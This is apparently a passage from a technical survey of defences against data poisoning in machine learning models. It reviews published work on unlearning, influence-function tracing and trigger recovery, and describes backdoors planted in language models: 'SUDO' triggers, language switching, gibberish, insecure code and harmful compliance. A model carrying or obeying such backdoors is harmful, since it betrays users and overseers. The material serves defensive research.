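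- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks weights without further training. It calculates the Fisher information F, a measure of how much a weight affects the model's predictions on a set of examples. If a weight's F on the forget set is more than α times its F on the whole training set, SSD multiplies that weight by λ × F(training set) ÷ F(forget set), or by 1 if the result is greater than 1. With λ = 1, a weight that matters ten times as much for the poison shrinks to a tenth.

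Two other methods change only the last few layers. One retrains them from scratch on the retain set, and the other continues training them from their current state.

Gradient ascent has an obvious weakness. The loss on the forget set has no maximum, so the method can keep changing the weights long after the poison has stopped mattering, until the model no longer works. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) was designed to avoid this. Let r be the probability that the new model assigns to a poisoned output, divided by the probability that the original poisoned model assigned to it. For each output, NPO minimises

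(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the output's log probability multiplied by 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). At the start, r = 1 and the multiplier is 1, so NPO behaves just like gradient ascent. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 when the output has become ten times less likely and to 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. The updates therefore fade as the model forgets.

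### Eight methods with a complete list of the poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, ICLR 2025, revised January 2026) tested all of these methods except NPO under favourable conditions. Each of the eight methods received every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

The researchers used two models. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 100 passes through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and they fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for ten passes through 25,000 film reviews to recognise positive and negative opinions. In the main tests, about 1.5% of the training examples were poisoned.

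They used four kinds of poison:

- images that reduce the classifier's accuracy on everything
- images that make it misclassify one particular test image
- reviews that teach GPT-2 to give the attacker's answer when a review mentions Disney
- examples with random noise added, which hardly affects what the model does but leaves a measurable trace in it

Success was easiest to measure for the first kind, because the unlearned model's accuracy should return to that of a retrained one. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, averaged over eight runs, after each method had used its full budget.

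| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent on the retain set | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Continued training of the last three layers | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Retraining of the last three layers | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |

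Full retraining reached 89.24% accuracy. With 750 poisoned images, plain gradient descent recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy using a tenth of the computation. SCRUB recovered about half. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this attack, which is harsher than their figures justify. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ left the classifier at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes.

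The ranking of the methods changed with the kind of poison. Gradient descent, the best method against general damage, did little or nothing to remove targeted errors or the traces of random noise. Gradient ascent removed some of both from the image classifier, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by well over ten percentage points. None of the methods tested on the Disney backdoor removed it from GPT-2. Retraining GPT-2's last three layers left it unable to label any test review correctly, probably because it could no longer write the label.

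SSD did better in earlier studies of image backdoors. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their own attacks, which were more carefully optimised than the simple patterns in those studies.

Some of the conditions were artificial. The researchers let the first attack alter its images without limit, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. The targeted attack succeeded on only about 29% of the images they tried, so its unlearning results come from those images. The researchers also chose the 10% limit on computation. Gradient descent reached 83.67% accuracy with 2% of the original computation and 87.71% with 10%, and a developer might use more than 10% to avoid an extremely expensive retraining run.

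### Why standard tests missed the failures

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership test, which estimates whether an example was in the training data. The simplest version flags an example if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, since models usually predict their training data better than new data. After successful unlearning, the test should flag forgotten examples no more often than examples the model was never trained on.

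Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but it was easy to pass. The test barely detected the forget set even before unlearning, at least at a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 1%.

The random-noise poison provides a more sensitive test. The researchers take a clean example x, add random Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and train on the result. For text, they add the noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Afterwards, they compute g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean input x, and then

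I = (g · ξ) ÷ (σ‖g‖).

If the model has no trace of ξ, then g and ξ are independent and I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training on the noisy example left a trace, the mean moves away from 0.

In one test on ResNet-18 with 750 noisy images, the mean was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and 0.23 away after noisy gradient descent. With fresh noise that the model had never seen, the mean was 0.01. The chance error in an average of 750 values is about 0.04, so a shift of 0.23 is clear evidence that a trace remained. The test needs only one trained model, whereas the more powerful membership tests need hundreds.

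No method passed the noise test on both models. Before unlearning, a threshold that flagged 1% of fresh noise in the image classifier flagged 2.8% of the poison. Ordinary gradient descent left this figure unchanged. Noisy gradient descent reduced it to 1.5%, with 87.3% accuracy, and gradient ascent to 1.8%, with 62.1% accuracy.

These failures matter more for privacy than for safety, because the noise was harmless. A developer could accept a faint trace of poison in a model that no longer does what the attacker wanted. The targeted errors and the Disney backdoor are stronger evidence against unlearning as a defence, because the harmful behaviour survived. A developer can still use the noise test to check a method in advance, by adding noise to a few of its own training examples and later seeing whether the method removes the trace. However, the test cannot directly measure the effect of an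 attacker's poison.

### Two possible causes

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons why poison is harder to unlearn than ordinary data. The first is that poison moves the model's weights further. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on features from ResNet-18. Retraining without 384 poisoned examples changed the weights much more than retraining without 384 random clean ones. An unlearning method with a limited number of steps may therefore stop before it reaches the retrained weights.

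The second proposed reason is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data does not correct. A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose that it predicts

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₂ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Clean training data never contains the trigger, and without poison w₂ would be 0. The attacker's examples have pushed it to nearly 5. For the squared error, the gradient with respect to w₂ is 2(ŷ − y)x₂, which is zero for every clean example. The developer can continue clean training forever without changing w₂.

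Gradient ascent on the poison does change w₂, but the poisoned examples give no indication of where to stop. Suppose a poisoned example has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and a target of 5, and w₂ starts at 4.9. Each step of ascent multiplies the distance between w₂ and 5 by 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05, w₂ reaches the correct value of 0 after about 41 steps, and ten steps later it is about −8. If w₂ had started at 5.1, ascent would have increased it and it would never have reached 0.

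Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this second idea on linear regression with artificial data. Training on clean data did move the model almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison. When they instead removed clean examples with an equally large combined effect, clean training moved the model in a direction closer to the change needed.

Both experiments used models far simpler than an LLM. In an LLM, almost any text can affect almost any weight. Clean pretraining did weaken the German-switching backdoor in Pythia, so clean data and poison are not completely separate in a language model. But the backdoor faded so slowly that a weaker version of the same explanation, in which they are partly separate, is plausible.

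### The order of training also matters

Even a perfectly tuned method may lack the information it needs. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that use only gradients on the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO without a retain set. They proved that, in linear regression with more parameters than data, two models trained on the same datasets in different orders respond differently to identical gradient ascent. Their predictions eventually move apart exponentially with the number of steps. After enough steps, at most one of them can match a given retrained model.

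They then looked for the same effect in Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence, covering instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, kept the other three datasets in the same order, and then tried to unlearn the refusals. The right target in all four cases was therefore the same model, retrained without the refusals, but the results of unlearning differed widely. In some models, the change in mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on when the model had learned the refusals.

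Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the refusals came last. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of refusal phrases by 2.9 in that case and by 7.2 to 14.9 in the others. This is mildly encouraging for poison from pretraining, which a model sees long before the end of its training. But results from a benchmark that adds the poison at the very end may not carry over to poison added earlier.

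In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 requests, then unlearned one of the wordings. The other wording also became much less likely in only two of six training orders. A developer who checks only the exact sentences in the poison could miss that the model may still give a harmful answer in different words.

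The theorem rules out a guarantee for one class of methods, which does not include those that also train on the retain set. It does not show how close a method can come to a retrained model in a particular case, and Yu and colleagues did not compare their language models with retrained ones.

### Recovering facts that poison has overwritten

Poison can damage a model's true knowledge as well as add false knowledge, so good unlearning should restore the true knowledge. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as where each was born, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of them. They added up to five correct facts about unrelated subjects to each passage, then trained the model further on these passages.

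The clean model answered 65.84% of the questions correctly. Surprisingly, the unrelated facts made the corruption more effective. Accuracy fell only to 61.46% without them, but to 44.45% with five. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods, all of which also trained on ordinary web text to protect the model's general abilities. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, and maximizing the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the forget set and those of the corrupted model.

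NPO raised accuracy from 44.45% to 63.91%, almost the level of the clean model. Gradient ascent lowered it to 38.03%, and the KL method left it at 44.65%. The next table shows the results with four unrelated facts per passage, for questions that the clean model answered correctly and the corrupted one did not.

| Method | Correct answer recovered | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
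| NPO | 73.40% | 20.21% | 6.38% |
| KL method | 39.23% | 49.72% | 11.05% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.28% | 66.31% | 12.41% |

All three methods usually removed the planted answer, but gradient ascent mostly replaced it with another wrong one. Testing only for the attacker's false facts would have made the methods look similar. NPO recovered true facts without access to any document that stated them, which suggests that the false passages had suppressed the original knowledge without erasing it. Recovery worked best for the kinds of fact that the clean model recalled well, such as citizenship, and worst for those it recalled poorly, such as causes of death.

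The content of the forget set also affected the results. When the researchers removed unrelated facts from the passages before unlearning, the KL method reached 58.74% in the most heavily corrupted model. A developer who knows which sentence in a document is false may get a better result by unlearning only that sentence.

No unlearning method restored accuracy after a cruder form of corruption. The researchers took encyclopedia passages and replaced common names with those of five of the famous people, so that a passage about someone called John became one about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.28% to 30.86%, and after unlearning it was between 28.39% and 32.41%.

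### Using earlier checkpoints

NPO's success in the *RESTOR* experiment may depend on details of the set-up. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) applied NPO to the same benchmark with other models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO raised accuracy only from 44.31% to 48.45%, while a clean model scored 64.80%. In OLMo-2-7B, it lowered accuracy from 37.60% to 34.73%. The two studies also used different software, so it is hard to say whether the models or the software caused the weaker results.

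Their own method, model state arithmetic, uses a checkpoint from before the model saw the poison. Let θ₀ be the weights of that checkpoint. The developer fine-tunes it on the forget set to get θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is an estimate of what the poison does to a model that has not yet learned it. The developer then subtracts this from the final model:

θ(unlearned) = θ(final) − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α controls how much to subtract. If clean data is available, the developer can make a similar estimate from a sample of it and add that back.

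In Llama, this raised accuracy to 63.95%, recovering about 96% of the loss. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy reached 47.80%, compared with 49.76% for a clean model. Using a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens before the poison still gave 45.67%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the false facts change the weights so distinctively that an old checkpoint can still reveal the change. The oldest checkpoints worked less well on another benchmark, where the task was to forget fictional authors.

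The method is promising for large developers, who already keep checkpoints and would need to train only on the forget set and perhaps an equally large sample of clean data. It also gives them a reason to record when each document was used in training. But the main tests added the forget set after pretraining, so a fairly capable clean checkpoint always existed. If poisoned examples are scattered through pretraining from the beginning, the only clean checkpoint may be from so early in training that it can barely produce coherent text.

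### Removing a backdoor from an 8-billion-parameter model

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) tested unlearning on trigger-based backdoors in current language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 7,192 clean examples and 799 poisoned ones, which taught the model to answer with science-fiction nonsense when the instruction contained a trigger. The triggers included altered spellings, unusual formatting and changes of wording.

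The forget set contained only about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples, and the retain set contained about three times as many clean ones. This made the task harder than when the developer has a complete list. RapidUn trains in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set, like NegGrad+, but gives each example its own weight. It first estimates how much training on one example affects the model's loss on another. A poisoned example gets more weight if it strongly affects the loss on other poisoned examples, and less if it also affects the loss on clean ones.

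The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), measured with one answer per prompt and no random sampling. "Unseen triggers" are variants held out of the training data.

| Method | ASR, seen triggers | ASR, unseen triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 84.4% | 46.2% |
| Training on the small retain set only | 86.0% | 47.2% |
| Ascent and descent with equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% |
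| Retraining on all the clean data | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the improvement came from combining ascent with descent, and the weighting lowered ASR for seen triggers by about another ten percentage points. The lower ASR for unseen triggers suggests that the model lost part of the general behaviour, not just its response to particular strings. Clean training alone did not help. This fits the idea that clean examples do not correct the change that poison makes, but a retain set of about 120 examples is a weak test of that idea.

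On a larger dataset of 57,000 examples, RapidUn fell much further short of retraining. It reduced the ASR for seen triggers by 29.0 percentage points, while retraining reduced it by 96.7. RapidUn took 0.13 hours on one processor, compared with 10 hours for retraining, which Zhao and colleagues present as a 77-fold speed-up. That would be valuable to someone who no longer has the original data, but retraining is the better choice for a developer who has the data and a complete list of the poisoned examples.

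### How far these results reach towards poisoned pretraining data

Approximate unlearning is most needed when a model was poisoned during pretraining, because exact unlearning may then be infeasible, whereas it is usually practical after fine-tuning on poisoned data. But none of these experiments removed poison that a model had learned during pretraining and carried through post-training.

The differences in scale are large. The broadest comparison of methods used a language model with 355 million parameters and a poison rate of about 1.5%, roughly 9,000 times the lowest rate that planted the gibberish backdoor. *RESTOR* used a bigger model, but corrupted and repaired it through the same small set of added weights (LoRA), so the repair only had to change the weights that held the damage. Poison in pretraining can affect every weight, and post-training then changes those weights again.

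Computation is not the main obstacle. In the 13-billion-parameter gibberish experiment, one pass through the 250 poisoned documents would take about 1/600,000 of the computation used for the original training. A budget of 10% of the original computation would also allow training on 26 billion tokens of clean text.

It is less clear whether unlearning a document also removes what the model inferred from it. The most persistent poison in the agent experiment was prose that stated a link between a trigger and a command. Gradient ascent or NPO would make the model less likely to produce those sentences, but the developer needs the agent to stop running the command. The experiment with two wordings of the same answer suggests that the agent could still run it after unlearning.

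A complete list of the poisoned examples usually reveals the trigger and the target behaviour, so the developer can also measure the attack success rate directly and train the model to respond normally when the trigger is present. Training of this kind nearly eliminated the German backdoor in Pythia, even when done without the trigger. This is suppression in Yoon and colleagues' sense, and the developer would have to check that the effect survives further fine-tuning.

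Researchers could test all this without an expensive new pretraining run. Hu and colleagues already have poisoned agents and matching clean ones, and they know which documents they planted. Anyone with access to these models and data could apply each unlearning method to the poisoned agents and compare the results with the clean ones.

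## Unlearning when the poison is only partly known

A developer who finds some poisoned examples can seldom be sure of having found them all. A tip-off might expose one dishonest website but not three others run by the same attacker. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) calls the task of repairing a model in this situation corrective unlearning. The developer has a trained model, its training data and a list of some manipulated examples, and wants to remove the effect of every manipulated example, including those not on the list.

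Goel and colleagues judge success by the model's accuracy both on inputs that the manipulation affects, such as images with a trigger, and on all other inputs. Good corrective unlearning should improve the model, whereas deleting sound data for privacy reasons usually makes it slightly worse.

### Why retraining is no longer the ideal

Retraining is the ideal only when the list of poisoned examples is complete. If the list is partial, the remaining data still contains poison, and retraining on it can teach the model the same backdoor again. Approximate methods that train on the remaining data have the same problem.

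Goel and colleagues measured this on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images. They added a small white patch to 500 images (1%) and gave them all the same wrong label. Then they identified a random 10% to 100% of these images to each unlearning method. Retraining without the identified images did not weaken the backdoor at all when they made up less than 80% of the poison. Even 80% was not enough to remove it, because 100 poisoned images were still in the training data. The pattern was similar when they poisoned only 100 images, so a small remainder can evidently sustain this backdoor.

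How much of the poison a developer has to find therefore depends on how much the attacker planted. If the attacker planted k examples and a model can train on m of them without learning the backdoor, retraining works once the developer has found a share of at least

1 − m/k.

In the pretraining experiments with the gibberish backdoor, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it, but 100 were not. If 100 can remain without implanting the backdoor (m = 100), a developer would have to find 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 96% of 2,500 or 99.6% of 25,000. Retraining with an incomplete list may therefore still work, but the developer doesn't know the total number of poisoned documents (k) or how many can safely remain (m).

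The experiment also assumed that the identified examples were a random sample of the poison, as they would be if the developer carefully inspected a random part of the dataset. This is reasonable when 1% of the examples are poisoned. But if an attacker has planted 250 pages among a billion, the developer would have to inspect 100 million pages to find about 25 of them. A filter or a tip-off could find some poison with less work, but it would probably find the most conspicuous examples rather than a random sample.

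Another option is to use the known poison to find the rest, for example by training a classifier on it. Goel and colleagues point out that results from learning theory suggest this may be impossible when few examples are known, the data is complex and the manipulation is subtle.

### Shrinking the weights that carry the backdoor

One method in the comparison, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), did remove the white-patch backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the poisoned images. SSD shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the forget set. It does no further training, so the undiscovered poison can't reintroduce the backdoor. The undiscovered images also hardly affect the calculation of which weights matter for ordinary data, because that calculation averages over the whole training set.

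However, SSD reduced the models' accuracy on images without the trigger by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It also failed completely against another manipulation, which swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Retraining did better against this manipulation and improved steadily as the list grew.

A likely reason is that the white-patch backdoor depended heavily on a few weights. Some weights were about 800 times as important for the poisoned images as for the rest of the data. With the swapped labels, no weight reached a ratio of 200, and the effect seemed to be spread more evenly across the weights. A shifted opinion in a language model may resemble the swapped labels more than the white patch, in which case dampening a few weights would not remove it. None of these studies tested that.

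Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, reduced the damage that SSD causes. SSD compares two estimates of each weight's importance, one for the forget set and one for the training data. If the second estimate is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and the method shrinks a weight that the model needs. An existing variant of SSD estimates importance from the squared length of the model's output vector. Potion uses the length itself:

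importance of weight i = average over examples of |∂‖f(x)‖ ÷ ∂θᵢ|,

where f(x) is the model's output for example x. The derivative of the squared length equals 2‖f(x)‖ times the derivative of the length, so squaring gives extra weight to examples with large outputs and produces more extreme estimates.

Potion also chooses how strongly to dampen the weights. It tries several settings and measures how often the model still gives the known poisoned images the attacker's labels. It uses this measurement to estimate the effect on the unknown poisoned images, and adds a margin because the estimate is imperfect.

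Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the images poisoned, and with lists containing anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them. They counted a triggered image as healed if the model gave it the correct label again.

| Method | Triggered images healed | Average loss of accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | – |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
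| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41 points |

A loss of 1.41 points is acceptable for removing a dangerous backdoor, and dampening weights takes much less computation than retraining. But every image on the lists was poisoned. Real investigators also flag clean examples by mistake, and dampening the weights that matter for those would harm the model. The additional tests covered other triggers, a larger dataset and a vision transformer, but no language models.

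### Tracing a bad output back to the training data

Sometimes the developer has seen the model produce a harmful output but has not identified any poisoned examples. Influence functions can trace the output to the training examples responsible by estimating how it would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less.

Let L(z) be the loss on example z, and suppose that training has brought the weights θ to a minimum of the average loss. If the developer gives training example z a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves by about

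Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Let t be a test case consisting of an input and the model's bad output. The loss on t changes by ∇L(t)ᵀΔθ, so the influence of z on t is

I(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that training on z made the bad output more likely. Negating the expression gives the rise in loss instead of the fall.

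In a simple case, the model is a single number θ, which it predicts for every input, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². Nine clean examples have y = 0 and one poisoned example has y = 10. Training sets θ to the average y, which is 1, and H is also 1. The influence of an example on the attacker's target of 10 is (1 − 10)(1 − y), which is 81 for the poisoned example and −9 for each clean one.

Influence functions identify poison much less reliably in deep networks. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is practical to invert. On six combinations of dataset and attack, only 0.4% to 3.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Removing all the flagged images and retraining stopped the attack in three of the six cases.

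Their own method measures how the influence changes when they alter the test case. In the small example, changing the target from 10 to 0 lowers the poisoned example's score from 81 to −9 and raises each clean example's score from −9 to 1. For an image classifier, the developer

1. takes one test image that the poison causes the model to misclassify,
2. makes altered copies, each with a random new label and a change such as blurring or rotation,
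3. calculates how much each training image's influence falls for each copy, and
4. flags the training images whose influence falls sharply for nearly all the copies.

Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 classifier with three attacks. One uses a visible patch as the trigger, and another uses a faint pattern across the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, makes the model misclassify a particular image by subtly altering training images without changing their labels. The last column of the table shows how many of the flagged images were poisoned.

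| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned images | Recall | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Faint pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% |

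After retraining without the flagged images, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% in all six cases. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, retraining worked even though the method had found less than a fifth of the poison. When the researchers removed the rest of the poison instead, the attack still succeeded every time, so it depended on the few images the method had found. In this case, a list of the most influential examples was far more useful than a random list of the same length. For the faint pattern, however, the developer had to find nearly all of the poisoned images.

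The method flagged many clean images, including about 3,260 (6.6% of the clean data) for the faint pattern on CIFAR-10. Retraining or further training on the remaining data still worked well, while SSD and SCRUB removed the attack but noticeably reduced accuracy. On a dataset of larger images, starting from ten misclassified images instead of one raised the share of correctly flagged patch examples from 49.0% to 67.2%.

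A known poisoned training image can be a worse starting point for finding poison than a bad output. When the method started from a poisoned image in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, it found only 8.4% of the poison and did not stop the attack, though it succeeded on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues argue that poisoned examples depend on each other less than the bad output depends on all of them.

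### What tracing would cost for a language model

These experiments used image classifiers. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, the full Hessian in the formula would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, far too many to store, so it would have to be approximated.

The developer also has to calculate the gradient of the loss on every training document, which takes about as much computation as the original training run. Including altered copies of the test case adds little computation, because the developer can calculate H⁻¹∇L(t) once for each copy and compare all the results with each training gradient in the same pass.

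Tracing poison through a whole pretraining corpus takes a lot of computation, and the developer still has to repair the model afterwards. Searching a shortlist of documents takes much less. If the bad output concerns one software library and 0.1% of the corpus mentions it, searching only that part cuts the gradient computation to a thousandth. This could miss poison that does not mention the library. For a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, the developer can check every example.

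The quality of the results is less certain than the amount of computation required. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but post-training moves an assistant away from the minimum for web text. The method also needs a text equivalent of the altered copies, perhaps a reworded prompt with a different answer. If it wrongly flagged 6.6% of documents, as it did with the images, a developer with a billion documents would lose 66 million of them.

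### Training a model to state its own trigger

A developer who has recovered the trigger but found no poisoned examples can still train the model to respond normally when the trigger is present. How well this works depends on how accurate the recovered trigger is.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, had the poisoned model itself propose triggers. This doesn't work if someone simply asks. A model that has learned "this trigger leads to this behaviour" usually cannot answer the reverse question of which trigger leads to the behaviour. The researchers therefore

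1. fine-tuned the model on its own training data in reverse, so that it learned to produce the prompt from the answer,
2. asked it to propose a trigger that would make it misbehave on a given request,
3. added the proposed trigger to ten such requests and had an LLM judge count how often the bad behaviour appeared, and
4. used reinforcement learning to make successful proposals more likely.

If s is the share of requests on which the proposed trigger worked and l is a score for shortness, the reward was

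½ × s × (1 + l).

A single token has l = 1, and longer proposals score lower. A short trigger that does not work scores zero. The researchers also stored good proposals and reused them in later training steps. Without this, one model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to prefer it.

In one run, the model first generated the candidate trigger "fake weight loss drug", then the real trigger, "SUDO", followed by a meaningless string, and finally "SUDO" alone. In four of the five main experiments, the reward rose from near zero to a high level within a short period of training.

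Shen and colleagues then took the five best proposals for each backdoor and created about 1,000 examples that paired them with safe answers. They added these to the original fine-tuning data, which still contained the poison, and trained the model again. The code backdoor was in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the others were in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the ASR on prompts with the real trigger, apparently based on one answer per prompt. BEEAR is an earlier defence that searches for a change to the model's internal representations rather than a string of words.

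| Backdoor | No unlearning | Triggers from gradient search | BEEAR | Triggers the model proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.4% | 73.9% | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| Same goal, planted with harmless-looking examples | 67.3% | 49.4% | 42.0% | 5.1% |
| Ignores the topic limits in its system prompt | 85.4% | 69.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Writes gibberish | 100% | 100% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 0% |

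Gradient search (GCG) usually left most of the backdoor in place, because a string that happens to cause bad behaviour is a poor substitute for the real trigger. BEEAR was better than the new method in two cases, but it cut the gibberish model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 39.7% to 11.9%.

The new method hardly changed MMLU-Pro scores, but it made some models worse at XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The largest drop was from 86.8% to 70.4%. The model that reached 0% for insecure code with the trigger also improved without it, from 17.3% of tests before unlearning to none afterwards. The extra training therefore seems to have improved its code in general, not only its response to the trigger.

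The proposed triggers did not have to match the real ones exactly. The gibberish trigger was a character repeated ten times. The model proposed only five repetitions, but these were enough to activate the backdoor and then to remove it.

The method applies to fewer cases than its results suggest. The developer must know the bad behaviour to reward the right proposals, so the method would miss a political slant that the developer did not suspect. The poison also made up 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data. The reversed training data included that poison, and in the researchers' tests reinforcement learning failed without the reversal step, so the method does not suit a company that has downloaded a model without its training data.

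If every poisoned example contains the recovered trigger, a developer who has the fine-tuning data can find the rest of the poisoned examples with a text search and retrain without them. Unlearning based on the trigger is more useful when the poison was in pretraining, or when the training examples describe the trigger in varied ways that a search would miss. Shen and colleagues tested neither case.

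### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

A developer might hope to weaken backdoors they know nothing about. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a model to ignore one trigger can make it respond less to others.

The researchers used six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model contained up to eight backdoors, and each backdoor had a trigger of three rare words. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model switch to French or German, write in a positive or negative tone, write only in capitals or in lower case, or produce the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To plant the backdoors, the researchers continued pretraining for 50 batches of 1,024 texts, with each backdoor in 1% of the texts.

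To remove one backdoor, they trained for another 20 batches in which 1% of the texts (about 205 in total) contained its trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. They then tested every backdoor on 1,000 prompts, with one answer per prompt and no random sampling.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Training on clean data for the same length had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the suppression. The model's general abilities hardly changed during removal.

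Unlearning failed mainly on the two backdoors that output a fixed sentence. Removing other kinds of backdoor left their attack success rate close to 100% on average, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. This is discouraging for defence against poisoned agents, because the backdoor that survived a full clean post-training pipeline also produced a fixed output, the same command every time.

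Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing what each removal does inside the model. For each component ℓ, such as an attention head, they measure the average change d(ℓ) in its activations on prompts with a given trigger. The distance between removals A and B is then

distance = Σ |d_A(ℓ) − d_B(ℓ)|,

with the sum running over all components. When removing backdoor A changed the model in much the same places as removing backdoor B would have, B usually disappeared too. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The measure compares the size of the changes in each component but not their direction, so a small distance does not prove that the two removals do the same thing.

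A defender also can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires prompts containing the trigger and a model with the backdoor already removed. The distance helps explain the results but can't confirm that a particular model is safe.

Bouger and colleagues propose using the effect as a kind of vaccination, in which a developer plants harmless backdoors and then removes them in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoors as well. The closest test used the Gaperon models, whose makers had deliberately included French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later planted the lower-case backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter version, and removing it also weakened the two original ones. This shows that the effect can extend to backdoors planted during pretraining, although this was one favourable combination among several.

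The similarity of the triggers is a more serious weakness. The models may have learned to ignore any three rare words in the middle of a text, which would not help against a trigger such as a date or a topic. The researchers tried one very different trigger, a row of ten owl emojis for the positive-tone backdoor. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could also choose a behaviour whose removal changes different parts of the model.

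### Making a model indifferent to an estimated trigger

Unlearning can also fail by removing the attacker's answer but leaving the model's reaction to the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label news articles as sport. Gradient ascent reduces the probability of "sport", but the probabilities must still add up to 1. If p_k is the probability of class k, each step raises the raw score of every other class in proportion to p_k. The class that was second most likely gains the most, so the trigger may now make the model answer "business".

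Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train the model to treat a text in the same way with and without the trigger. If p and q are its predictions for the two versions, and h and h′ its internal representations of them, their method minimises

classification loss on clean text + [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + 0.1 × (1 − cosine similarity of h and h′) + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

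KL again measures how much two predictions differ, and the last term keeps the weights θ close to their original values θ₀. The defender does not need to know which wrong answer the attacker wanted, because the method discourages any change the trigger causes.

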